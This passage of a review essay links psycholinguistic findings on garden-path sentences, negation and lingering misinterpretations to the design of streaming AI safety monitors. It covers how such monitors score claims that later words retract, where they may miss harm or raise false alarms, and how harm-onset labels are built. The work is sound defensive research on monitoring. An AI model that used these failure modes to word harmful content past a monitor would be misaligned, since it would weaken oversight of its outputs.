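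A steeper conversion from bits to milliseconds would not fix this. Timkey and colleagues compared critical words in garden-path sentences with words of equal surprisal in ordinary text, and rereading took far longer in the garden-path sentences. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, it averaged 1,840 milliseconds, compared with 802 in ordinary text. To explain even a low estimate of the extra rereading time on the following word, the ambiguity would have to add about 34 bits, making the word about 17 billion times less likely, but no word in the experiment had a surprisal above 25 bits.

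Better models are unlikely to help either, since the larger models in the study predicted smaller effects, though all of them were small by today's standards. Restricting a model to fewer readings made no real difference, even when it could keep only one grammatical analysis at a time. This suggests that dropping a reading too early is not enough to explain the delay, and that a full account must also include the work of repairing the mistake.

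*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) presents models whose surprisal does account for the slowdown, which would place the shortfall in the usual models rather than in surprisal itself. Zhou and colleagues instead change the measure. They count only how much a word shifts probability between grammatical structures, ignoring how surprising the word is otherwise, and get a better fit to garden-path reading times.

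Ceháková and Chromý (2026), in *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?*, asked people to complete unfinished Czech sentences and counted how often each reading came up. Of the measures they compared, these counts worked best, predicting both how much readers slowed down and their wrong answers to questions about the sentence. Surprisal predicted these weakly or inconsistently.

A mixture of the two accounts fits the eye-tracking results best. When reading goes smoothly, people seem to adjust their expectations much as the parallel account describes. But sometimes a new word fits none of the interpretations they are still considering, and they have to go back and reinterpret the sentence. In those cases, they had committed to their first interpretation more firmly than the probabilities justified.

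### Meanings that readers leave open

Readers have to choose between word meanings as well as between grammatical structures. In 1990, Frazier and Rayner tested whether readers always choose a meaning immediately. They tracked readers' eye movements on sentences containing two kinds of ambiguous word. Some had unrelated meanings, such as "jam" (a fruit spread or a line of cars). Others had related senses, such as "newspaper" (a printed object or the company that publishes it). The words that settled the meaning came either before the ambiguous word or well after it.

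When the words that settled the meaning came late and pointed to the less common one, readers looked back more often in sentences with words like "jam", a sign that they had already chosen a meaning and had to revise it. Words like "newspaper" caused less difficulty. Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers make minimal semantic commitments: they choose early only if waiting would leave the word with no usable meaning or with incompatible ones. A reader can think of a newspaper without deciding between the paper and the company, but no general idea of "jam" covers both the fruit spread and a traffic jam.

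The hypothesis allows that readers settle some questions they could leave open. "Ann and Tom earned £500" might mean £500 each or £500 together, and it seems possible to read on without deciding. In *Taking on Semantic Commitments, II Collective Versus Distributive Readings*, Frazier, Pacht and Rayner tracked people's eye movements as they read similar sentences, where the word that settled the meaning came either early or late. When it came late, readers had committed to one of the two meanings before reaching it.

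Readers may not always leave a word's related senses open. In *Semantic commitment and lexical underspecification in the Maze*, Duff, Brasoveanu and Rysling adapted Frazier and Rayner's sentences to a task in which 48 people built each sentence word by word, choosing each time between the correct next word and one that did not fit. A wrong choice ended the sentence, so it helped to have a definite idea of what the sentence was about. This time, a late switch to the less common meaning slowed people down both for words with related senses and for words with unrelated meanings, with no reliable difference between the two. If that is right, readers can leave a sense open as a strategy, and drop that strategy when a task rewards early decisions.

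The evidence for this is weaker than for the eye-movement results above. The researchers found no difference, but their estimate was imprecise enough to allow a moderate one, and they say they may have failed to replicate the 1990 result. But the idea fits Altmann and Kamide's finding that people looked later when there was no judgement task.

### When "some" comes to mean "not all"

Speakers also convey more than their words literally mean. "I ate some of the biscuits" is true even if the speaker ate all of them, but most listeners will infer that a few are left. Huang and Snedeker (2011) measured how long this inference takes in *Logic and conversation revisited*. Twenty students watched a series of stories. In one, a girl ended up with two of the four ice cream sandwiches, a boy had the other two, and another girl had all three ice cream cones. The students then heard "Point to the girl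 that has some of the ice cream sandwiches".

Both girls have "some" of something in the strict sense, and the names of the two desserts sound the same until the last word. A student who took "some" to mean "not all" could pick out the right girl long before that last word. When the sentence had "two", "three" or "all" instead of "some", the students looked more at the right girl within about 300 milliseconds of the start of that word. With "some", they looked at both girls about equally at first, and began to favour the right one only after about 800 milliseconds.

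The inference was slow but common. When other students heard the instruction only up to the number or quantity word and had to choose, they chose the right girl about nine times in ten, with "some" as with the other words. Huang and Snedeker name two similar studies, one by Richard Breheny and one by Daniel Grodner and colleagues, that found no delay, so the 800 milliseconds should be read as the result of one experiment with particular stories, not as a constant of human comprehension. Negation may also take effect late, as *Psycholinguistic Investigation of the Immediate Interpretation of Plural Nouns* (Gulgowski and Błaszczak, 2020) found for one aspect of the meaning of Polish plurals.

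### What a reader has settled by "autism"

People commit earliest to the parts of a meaning they need to continue: which word they are hearing, which thing it refers to, who is doing what to whom, and which of two unrelated meanings applies. They do most of this within a few hundred milliseconds, even if the next word could prove them wrong. They can delay choosing between related senses of a word, and they may take most of a second to work out what a speaker implies but doesn't say.

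Someone who reads "Vaccines cause autism" has very probably understood by the third word that vaccines are the cause and autism the effect. They may not yet know, for example, whether the claim covers all vaccines or how often the effect is supposed to occur. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, they reach "according to" within half a second and "retracted" after a little more than two seconds, which is long enough to understand the claim before learning that the paper was retracted.

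But people can understand a claim without believing it. The participants in these experiments looked at cakes, pointed at girls and reread sentences about deer, none of which required them to accept anything as true. A reader can immediately understand "Vaccines cause autism" and still wait to learn who is making the claim before deciding whether to believe it.

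## Late reversals and what readers keep of the rejected reading

In a late reversal, the words after a claim cancel it, deny it or attribute it to someone else. A reader who has understood "Vaccines cause autism" may not learn whether the claim stands until the end of the sentence or later. Readers usually notice the reversal, but with some kinds of sentence, many also keep the reading it ruled out.

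### How late a claim can change

A writer can change what a sentence seems to claim in several ways, and some make the reader wait much longer than others.

| Kind of change | Example | Latest point at which it can come |
|---|---|---|
| Negation before the key word | "Vaccines do not cause autism." | Before the claim is complete |
| Attribution at the end | "Vaccines cause autism, according to a 1998 paper that was later retracted." | The end of the sentence |
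| "If" or "unless" clause | "You can take these tablets together, unless you have kidney disease." | The end of the sentence |
| Irony | "Vaccines cause autism, and the moon is made of cheese." | Any later point, or never |
| Explicit correction | "Vaccines cause autism. That is false." | Any later point, even another message |
| Garden path | "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib." | The end of the sentence |

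In the first row, "not" is already in the prefix when "autism" appears, so a monitor that flags the sentence has misclassified it, and waiting for more text would not help.

An "unless" clause usually narrows a claim without withdrawing it. The advice about the tablets is safe for most people, but it is dangerous for a reader with kidney disease who stops at "together". An "if" clause at the end of a sentence works similarly.

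Irony is the hardest to time because writers often leave it unmarked. In the example, the mention of the moon shows that the writer is joking, but a parody might include the claim about vaccines without any such clue, and readers would need to know that they were reading a parody. A monitor could then read the whole text without finding any words that reverse the claim.

A garden-path sentence has to resolve before it ends, because otherwise it is ungrammatical. Psychologists have used garden-path sentences for their closest studies of what readers keep of a rejected reading, so much of the evidence below comes from sentences that, unlike the vaccine sentence, make readers revise the grammar.

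### How quickly readers use "not"

Even when "not" comes first, readers may not apply it immediately. Much of the evidence comes from the N400, a dip in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Every content word produces one, but it is larger for words that fit badly with what came before, such as the last word of "He spread the warm bread with socks". It also grows with a word's surprisal.

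Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed people sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" piece by piece and asked whether each was true. False sentences drew a larger N400 than true ones when the sentences lacked "not", but the pattern reversed when they contained it. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) illustrates the reversal with "A bee is not a truck", which drew a larger N400 than "A bee is not an insect". The brain seemed to react to the pairing of bee and truck as if "not" were absent.

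Fischler and colleagues took this as support for a two-step account, in which readers first understand "A sparrow is a vehicle" and only then deny it. A simpler possibility is that the N400 here reflects only how closely the two words are associated, in which case it would be little evidence of when readers apply the negation. According to the pragmatic account, the result arises because the test sentences use negation unnaturally. People normally use "not" to reject something that someone might have believed, and nobody thinks that a bee is a truck.

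Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) tested the pragmatic account in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* by recording 24 students who read for meaning and did not have to judge whether the sentences were true. Some sentences used negation informatively, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous". Others denied something nobody would suppose, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Other students had rated how natural the true negatives sounded, giving the informative kind an average of 3.9 out of 5 and the pointless kind 1.9.

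In the informative sentences, the false ending ("isn't very safe") drew a larger N400 than the true one, as it did in sentences without "not". In the pointless sentences, the N400 did not differ reliably between true and false endings. So readers can use a negation by the time they reach the key word, at least when the negation is informative. Nieuwland and Kuperberg do not rule out that readers need two steps in other circumstances, and they note that readers may have taken some of the pointless sentences, such as "Donald Trump isn't very poor", as ironic.

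Later experiments have not settled what makes the difference. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* describes a study in which people guessed the meanings of invented words. The word "not" still did not affect the N400, even though "A crilge is not a fish" is very informative to someone who has just guessed that a crilge is a fish. In reading-time experiments, Albu, Tsaregorodtseva and Kaup (2021), in *Contrary to Expectations*, found that the phrase "contrary to expectations" did not make "John hasn't eaten the soup" easier to read relative to its positive version, but longer stories that set up the expectation did.

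Word association doesn't explain everything either. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, showed people coloured shapes with sentences such as "The circle is not white". Nobody has a lifelong association between circles and whiteness, yet people judged true sentences faster than false ones only when there was no "not". Making the last word more predictable did not remove this difference between positive and negative sentences. Rück and colleagues also warn that some N400 research is circular, because some researchers assume that readers apply negation immediately and ask whether the N400 reflects it, while others use the N400 to find out whether they do.

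If readers do apply "not" late, as the two-step account holds, they seem to entertain the denied claim for only a fraction of a second. Haase and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiswede and colleagues in which people judged whether sentences were true. Participants' brain responses to true and false sentences differed after 500 to 800 milliseconds when there was no "not", and after 800 to 1,000 when there was. "Vaccines do not cause autism" should be one of the easier cases, because it denies something many people have heard.

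### Whether Anna dressed the baby

In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", Anna at first seems to be dressing the baby. Then "played" needs a subject, and only "the baby" is available. That leaves "dressed" without an object, so Anna must have dressed herself. A reader who has fully revised that first reading should no longer think that Anna dressed the baby.

Many readers still believe their first reading of a sentence after the rest of it has ruled that reading out. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) had 16 students read sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up on the ..." at their own pace, then answer a question such as "Did Anna dress the baby?" Across twelve sentences of this type, the students wrongly answered yes 66 per cent of the time. When the clauses were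 reversed, so that the sentence ended "while Anna dressed", they did so only 12.5 per cent of the time. With another 16 students, a comma after "dressed" cut wrong answers from 57 per cent to 11.5 per cent.

Students in the first group were about as confident when they wrongly said yes as when they correctly said no, with average ratings of 3.4 and 3.3 on a four-point scale, so they were not just guessing.

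The choice of verb matters because readers also draw inferences. If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he may well be hunting the deer, whatever the grammar implies. With verbs like "hunt", students said yes 49 per cent of the time even when the clause order prevented a garden path. "Anna dressed" can only mean she dressed herself, which largely blocks the inference, so most of the gap between 66 and 12.5 per cent must come from the first reading.

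Readers also keep the first reading more often when they have held it for longer. In another experiment, 24 students read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor", and 51 per cent of the time they accepted that Harry had chewed the steak. The figure rose to 73 per cent when the sentence began "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy", which put "steak" several words before "fell". The sentence about the crib, which later papers often quote, has no extra words after "baby" and would probably mislead fewer people than the one about the bed.

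### Why the first reading stays

Christianson and colleagues think readers stop revising too soon. In their account, readers make the baby the subject of "spit up", which makes the second half of the sentence work, but also keep it as the object of "dressed". This is an example of good-enough processing, the idea that people build only as much of a sentence's meaning as they need for the task at hand.

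Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) argue instead that readers do build the correct grammar but fail to suppress the meaning they first formed. They tracked people's eyes as they read a sentence that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". Readers slowed down at "himself", which clashes with "mother", so they must have made the mother the subject of "grew" and "gave". In a second experiment, people read a sentence that began "While Frank dried off the truck that was dark green was peed on", and then one in which Frank finished drying himself. They slowed down at the second sentence, apparently because they still had the idea that he had been drying the truck.

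However, readers can notice the clash at "himself" without having fully repaired the sentence. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *Lingering misinterpretation of garden-path sentences and structural representation*, ask whether readers are left with the wrong grammatical structure or only a leftover meaning. In their experiments with the same sentences, readers slowed down at "himself" whether or not they went on to answer the comprehension question correctly. That fits the suppression account. But Huang and Ferreira point out that a reader who takes the mother as the subject of "grew" while still treating her as the person the manager telephoned would also slow down.

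Readers may make all sorts of mistakes with these sentences simply because the sentences are hard. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, describes experiments by Chromý on Czech garden paths, in which readers gave more wrong answers about the first reading, as expected, but also about readings that the grammar had never allowed. If the first reading alone were the problem, errors about those other readings should not have increased.

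However, general difficulty does not explain the English results well. When students in the steak experiment were asked whether the steak fell to the floor, the garden path raised their error rate only from 7 to 12 per cent. They had understood the end of the sentence but kept the wrong idea about its beginning.

Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, doubt that one explanation fits every reader and sentence. They point out that readers' accuracy in earlier studies varied with the type of garden path, from about 80 per cent after a sentence that began "The publisher called up the editor and the author refused" to about 20 per cent after "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team". In their own Czech experiments, most readers reached a coherent reading that matched the text, some kept incompatible readings of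 different parts, and others never formed a coherent reading.

The evidence does not yet show whether readers keep the rejected reading because they don't finish repairing their first interpretation or because they fail to suppress it, and both may happen. Ceháková and Chromý's *Reading longer does not help* reports that neither how much readers slow down nor how much they reread seems to affect whether they recover from the garden path.

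### "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"

Most people take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that we should never ignore a head injury. Literally, it means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial. The psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich, who described the illusion in 1979, compared the sentence with "No missile is too small to be banned", which has the same structure and means that we should ban all missiles, however small. Fewer than one in ten of their participants interpreted the head injury sentence correctly.

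The last word decides the literal meaning. If it were "treated", the sentence would be sound advice, and most readers understand it that way. Unlike readers of a garden-path sentence, they don't notice anything wrong, and many find the literal meaning hard to accept even after an explanation.

Frances describes five experiments by Paape and colleagues with German speakers that count against the idea that the illusion arises because so many negative elements ("no", "too trivial", "ignored") overload memory. People with better working memory were just as prone to the illusion, but their knowledge of the world did affect it. Paape and colleagues suggest that readers lose the motivation to work through the negatives and settle for whatever makes sense.

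Readers may also assume that the writer made a slip. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* (Schlueter, Parker and Lau, 2019) describes a similar result for "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which people often understand to mean that the daughter received the candle. In both explanations, readers replace an absurd meaning with a plausible one.

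A monitor that correctly interpreted the literal meaning of the head-injury sentence would flag it as dangerous medical advice, though nearly all readers would understand it as safe advice. The illusion is harmless here because readers already have true beliefs about head injuries. Someone who already distrusts vaccines might misread a reassurance full of negatives as a warning, although this is speculation.

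### From test sentences to ordinary prose

A finished text can therefore be true while some of its readers believe something false that it seemed to state along the way. The Anna experiments show this clearly for one kind of sentence, but it probably happens less often in ordinary reading, because careful writers and most language models would put a comma after "dressed". Even with the comma, about one answer in nine was wrong.

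The test may also add errors. "Did Anna dress the baby?" introduces the wrong reading to people who might not have thought of it, and Schlueter and colleagues caution that answers to such questions do not always reflect what readers understood while reading. The students were also told not to reread, whereas a chatbot user can, although rereading seems to help less than expected.

On the other hand, people misread ordinary sentences too. Asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark, they tend to answer "two" without noticing that the question should have said Noah. They also miss the mistake in a sentence about where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. Someone skimming a long chatbot answer probably reads no more carefully than the participants in these experiments. Frances's review of 21 studies that directly tested good-enough processing found mixed evidence, so people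 read shallowly only under some conditions.

Explicit corrections are closer to the vaccine case than garden paths are. Christianson and colleagues cite several studies in which readers kept information from early in a text even after the text corrected it. In one, by Johnson and Seifert, people read stories in which a later passage corrected who or what an earlier expression referred to. The correct person or thing was less active in their minds than when the story had been right from the start.

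An attribution at the end of the sentence falls between these cases. A reader who reaches "according to a 1998 paper that was later retracted" doesn't have to reparse the sentence and only has to stop trusting the claim, which should be easier than working out what happened to Anna. But the reader still sees the claim first, as with a correction, and some readers may remember it without its source, though we can't tell how many from the experiments on Anna and the baby.

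They do show that preventing a wrong reading works much better than undoing it. Reordering the clauses or adding a comma removed most of the errors without changing the facts in the sentence. The vaccine sentence has a similar fix: "A 1998 paper, later retracted, claimed that vaccines cause autism." A reader or monitor that stops at any point in that version has never seen the claim without its source. A monitor built on a language model may need that help as much as a person does, since *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that language models also struggle with questions about garden-path sentences.

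## How language models treat a reading that later words rule out

Developers build most current monitors from language models. The safety classifiers in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and one labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as it arrives. If a language model keeps using a reading that later words have ruled out, a monitor built from it might too. It could still treat "Vaccines cause autism" as a claim after reading that the paper behind it was retracted. Garden-path sentences are a good test for this because researchers know exactly which reading fails and at which word.

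### Why earlier words keep their first interpretation

When a language model reads a token, it computes activations at every layer, which together make up the token's state. Later tokens draw on the states of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Nearly all models that write text are causal, meaning that a token's state cannot depend on the tokens after it. The state of "autism" therefore does not change when "retracted" arrives, and only the states of "retracted" and the words after it can record the correction.

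Rereading the text from the start doesn't help, because a causal model computes the same state for "autism" whenever the words before it are the same.

Some models can revise their reading of earlier words. BERT, an older Google model that analyses text, lets each word draw on the words on both sides of it. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, reran BERT from the beginning each time they added a word to a sentence, and measured how far the states of the earlier words moved. In "This is the public service", the word "public" looks like a noun until "service" turns it into a modifier. Its state moved by an average of 0.41 in cosine distance (zero means no change of direction) when that happened, compared with 0.34 when a comma came next. In garden-path sentences, the state of the misleading verb first drifted away from its final value, then almost reached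 it soon after the word that settled the grammar. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, found a similar disturbance and recovery in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. But a monitor built on such a model has to process the whole prefix again at every check, which takes a lot of computation in a long answer.

An easier remedy for causal models is to give them the text twice. The whole first copy precedes the second, so "autism" in the second copy can draw on "retracted" in the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the prompts they gave to seven models that answered without reasoning first. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports gains on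 labelling individual tokens, which is closer to what a streaming monitor does, but finds that models need extra training to use the repetition fully. Neither paper tested retractions, and the first copy of the claim stays in the context, where it may still influence the model.

### Two readings at once

A fixed state would be less of a problem if it recorded both readings of an ambiguous prefix. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for both readings in two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the object of a verb.

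In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may be what the politician signed or the subject of the next clause. The language model Pythia had features for both readings, and on average more than half of the features for each were active. When Hanna and Mueller turned up the features for subjects and turned off those for objects, the model's top prediction for the next word changed to one that fitted the reading in which the bill is the subject. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The model therefore represents both readings at once, one more strongly than the other, although the features they identified account for only part of its behaviour.

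They then asked Gemma comprehension questions about complete garden-path sentences. It got 83 per cent right for one type of sentence and 71 per cent for another, where guessing would give 50. But its answers hardly used the features that had distinguished the two readings in the prefix. The overlap was zero for one type and 0.2 per cent for the other. Many of the influential features promoted "yes" and tended to respond to phrases such as "Certainly". A safety verdict is also an answer to a question about a text, so a monitor could represent the grammar correctly and still reach its verdict without using that representation.

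### Models' mistakes about who hunted the deer

*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* describes an experiment in which people and models answered the same questions, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". People answered 37 per cent of these questions correctly, but they saw each word for less than half a second and could not look back. The models could see the whole sentence, yet the best one, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered only 78 per cent correctly.

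The right answer in these tests is "no", so a model that tends to say "yes" would seem to have misread the sentence even if it had not. A second task avoids this problem by having the models split each sentence in two, for example into "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all of them did this correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when the clause order prevented a garden path, and all of them did worse when the order allowed one.

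Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested 31 models on seven difficult kinds of sentence. With little reasoning, GPT-5 got 47 per cent right on the four garden-path types and 94 per cent on the other three. But garden paths don't explain all of its errors. On sentences like the one about the deer, GPT-5 did no better when the clauses came in the unambiguous order, so it may have inferred that a man hunting near a deer is hunting that deer. On the other three garden-path types, the garden path made it less accurate.

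More reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the type of garden path. But it lowered the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model by 28 to 51 points, and Qwen3Guard includes a classifier of that size. A monitor that labels every token also has little time to reason.

Strong models can also differ from people by reading too literally. On sentences like "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", GPT-5 gave the literally correct answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people. A monitor built on such a model could well raise a false alarm on that sentence.

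### What the abandoned reading leaves behind

A rejected reading can also affect what comes next. After a garden-path sentence, people are slightly more likely to complete "While the nurse washed" with an object, such as "the baby". *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested for the same effect in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

Ding gave each model a complete sentence and compared the probabilities of two starts to the next one. These were "While the nurse washed the baby,", in which the baby is the object, and "While the nurse washed, the baby", in which the baby begins a new clause. The first sentence's verb or missing comma could affect these probabilities without any misreading, so Ding used four versions of that sentence. They all began with "While the man" and ended with "into the woods", and differed only in the middle.

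| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | "hunted the deer ran" | "hunted, the deer ran" |
| Verb that cannot | "slept the deer ran" | "slept, the deer ran" |

Ding calls what remains of the abandoned reading its residue, and measures it as

(hunted − slept, without a comma) − (hunted − slept, with a comma).

Any effect of the verb alone or the comma alone cancels out, and only the version with "hunted" and no comma is likely to be misread.

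Ding ran this comparison on 22 of the models, and the residue was positive in every one. It averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the garden path roughly doubled the odds of making the baby the object. That is 76 per cent of the effect of "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man does hunt the deer. In text that 12 models wrote, the residue also raised the share of completions with an object by an average of five percentage points.

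The models also adapted to the correct reading. In 21 of the 22 models, the more surprising "ran" was in the first sentence, the less surprising the equivalent word tended to be in a second garden-path sentence. This adaptation favors the correct reading and mainly affects how the model reads, while the residue favors the wrong reading and mainly affects what the model writes.

To find where the residue came from, Ding used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's states with states from another text. In nine models, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is clearly a subject. On average, 37 per cent of the residue remained. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, about 1 per cent remained, though the estimates are uncertain enough that it could be as much as a fifth. Replacing the states of "ran into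 the woods" left the average residue intact. As a check, Ding used states of "the deer" from another context that still suggested the wrong reading, and most of the residue remained.

So the correct reading was available in the later states, but the models still used the old states of "the deer" when they continued the text. The architecture did not guarantee this, because the models could have relied on the later states alone.

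Ding chose the four-way comparison after seeing results from the first two models, and this could have biased the result. But the residue appeared again in all 22 models on sentences that Ding had set aside, although the typical effect was about half as large. An attempt to strengthen the wrong reading by adding context failed a preliminary check, so the evidence about causes comes mainly from patching.

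The residue was also no larger for sentences whose comprehension questions the models got wrong more often. A monitor could therefore pass a comprehension test and still retain a residue of the ruled-out reading.

### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

In the same paper, Ding tests explicit corrections, which are closer to the vaccine case. The models read "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then continued "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday, so the models had seen "Thursday" just as often. Ding built 200 such items, with corrections to days, places, professions and other facts.

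In eight of nine models, the old value still shifted later predictions towards itself after the correction, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats. That multiplies the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by roughly two to ten, but the models wouldn't necessarily answer "Thursday". If the control favours "Monday" by a thousand to one, a tenfold change still leaves "Monday" ahead by a hundred to one. The measure shows only that the old value keeps some influence, although Ding concludes that these models "still prefer" it.

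Ding then blocked attention to the Thursday sentence to see how the old value reached the answer. In most models, blocking it only from the answer made little difference, while blocking it from all later words removed most or all of the old value's influence. The old value had reached the answer through the later words, including the correction itself, so a model's states after a correction can still contain the old value. In three models, including the two largest, the answer drew on the Thursday sentence directly.

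Warning the model in advance seems to help. In six of the nine models, the old value had less influence when the label "Mistake:" came before the Thursday sentence. That fits the advice to put an attribution before the claim, although the text still corrected the day to Monday afterward.

### Would a monitor make the same mistake?

All these experiments tested general language models on constructed sentences, and a trained safety classifier might behave differently. Training can reverse the effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed a pull of 1.35 nats towards the old value, but its instruction-tuned version moved away from it by 2.2 nats. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also instruction-tuned, still showed the pull. The largest pull was in Qwen3-8B-Base, which belongs to the model family Qwen3Guard is built on.

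The effect on a monitor would depend on how it turns states into a verdict. A probe that averages a score over all tokens cannot change the scores it gave to "Vaccines cause autism". Suppose those four tokens score 0.9 each and the remaining twelve score 0.1 each. The average falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but any twelve tokens with that score would lower it as much, even if they had nothing to do with the claim. Many streaming monitors are stricter. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a text as unsafe if such a monitor flags it at any point, so later words cannot clear it.

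Kavumba and colleagues' monitor instead scores the state of the latest token, so its score can fall after the word "retracted". A residue of the earlier reading could still matter in borderline cases. Suppose the monitor would otherwise give the finished sentence a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If the pull carried over unchanged, 0.6 nats would raise this to about 31 per cent, and 2.3 nats would raise it to about 71 per cent, which crosses a threshold of one half. In "Vaccines do not cause autism. Correction: they do", by contrast, a residue of the true first sentence would make the monitor more likely to miss the false second one.

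Existing tests of safety classifiers don't settle this. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared harmful messages with harmless look-alikes, but not the same words in different orders. A direct experiment would give a monitor two versions of one sentence:

- "Vaccines cause autism, according to a 1998 paper that was later retracted."
- "According to a 1998 paper that was later retracted, vaccines cause autism."

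Both report the same thing, so a monitor should score them alike once they are complete. Word order might affect the score for other reasons, so the experiment also needs both orders with a harmless claim, such as "vaccines cause sore arms". If s is the monitor's log-odds that the finished text is harmful, the inherited residue is

(s for autism, claim first − s for autism, claim last) − (s for sore arms, claim first − s for sore arms, claim last).

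A positive result across many such sentences would mean that the harmful claim left a trace that the retraction did not remove. Researchers could run the test on both the monitor and the language model it came from to see whether safety training weakens the trace, and add neutral sentences at the end to see whether it fades. They could then replace the states at "vaccines cause autism" with those from the second version to see whether the score drops. They would also need corrections from real chatbot answers to learn how often the problem arises.

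The materials should not be hard to produce. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) already describes a classifier trained partly on about 156,000 harmless versions of harmful prompts, which keep the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary but change the intent. Pairs that differ only in the order of claim and retraction would be simpler to write, and developers could also use them to retrain a monitor that has this fault.

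## Marking the point where harmful content begins

To train a monitor that stops harmful text midway, a developer needs to know where in each harmful response the harm begins. Most streaming monitors, unlike the forecasting one from Kavumba and colleagues, use boundary detection, which asks after each token whether the text so far is already harmful. The right answer depends on the onset, the first point in an output at which harmful content is present. If the onset is token o, the label for the prefix ending at token t is

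y_t = 0 if t < o, and y_t = 1 if t ≥ o.

A safe response has no onset, so all its labels are 0.

A monitor can catch many more harmful responses as they stream if its training labels cover positions inside each response as well as the end. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained a small monitor that shares most of its computation with the model it watches. It caught 19.9 per cent of harmful responses as they streamed when only the last token of each training response was labelled. Labelling 128 earlier positions as well raised this to 83.5 per cent and hardly changed the monitor's accuracy on finished responses.

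Researchers disagree about where harmful content begins. Suppose a response contains a refusal, then a sentence introducing how people generally do what was asked, and then a procedure. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, put the onset where the procedure begins. By contrast, in an example Li and colleagues gave their labelling model, a sentence counts as harmful even though it only introduces steps for hurting a public figure.

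### Harmful sentences and the nouns in them

Li and colleagues' dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 responses with their prompts. A language model split each response into sentences and marked the ones it judged "harmful or sensitive". Li and colleagues then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, they labelled 33 per cent of all words as harmful.

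Li and colleagues had first tried two other methods, but rejected both after checking the results by hand. In one, they compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marked the words to which the two gave very different probabilities. In the other, they asked a model to make each sentence harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words.

They also trained a monitor on each set of labels and compared macro F1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught, and macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for benign responses. The monitor trained on the part-of-speech labels scored 97.9 out of 100, against 89.9 and 92.8 for the other two. These scores measure how well each monitor classifies whole responses, so they don't show which labels mark the right words.

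Labelling nouns is a problem because whether a noun is harmful depends on what the sentence says about the thing it names. One example from the deletion method is a sentence about igniting fires in vehicles, such as cars, trucks or boats, which becomes harmless when "igniting fires" is deleted. If the labelling model marks the original sentence as harmful, FineHarm's rule also marks "cars", "trucks" and "boats".

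A streaming monitor has a further difficulty, because it reads the noun before the rest of the sentence. If one training response is "Vaccines cause autism" and another is "Vaccines do not cause autism", the rule labels "Vaccines" harmful in the first and benign in the second, although the monitor has read the same word in both. From that word alone, it can only learn how often sentences that begin this way turn out to be harmful. A label meant to mark harm already in the text therefore trains the monitor to predict what comes next, and the user's prompt is often a good basis for that prediction.

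The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a manual check of FineHarm that found substantial noise in the labels. The team argues that harmfulness depends too much on context for a single token to have a stable label.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, a language model with two added classifiers. One scores each token. The other scores the whole response from its last token, and the developers remove it after training. The training loss combines three terms:

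L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic.

The first term penalizes wrong token scores and the second penalizes a wrong score for the whole response. The third penalizes a contradiction, in which the response counts as harmful but none of its tokens do. If h is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score,

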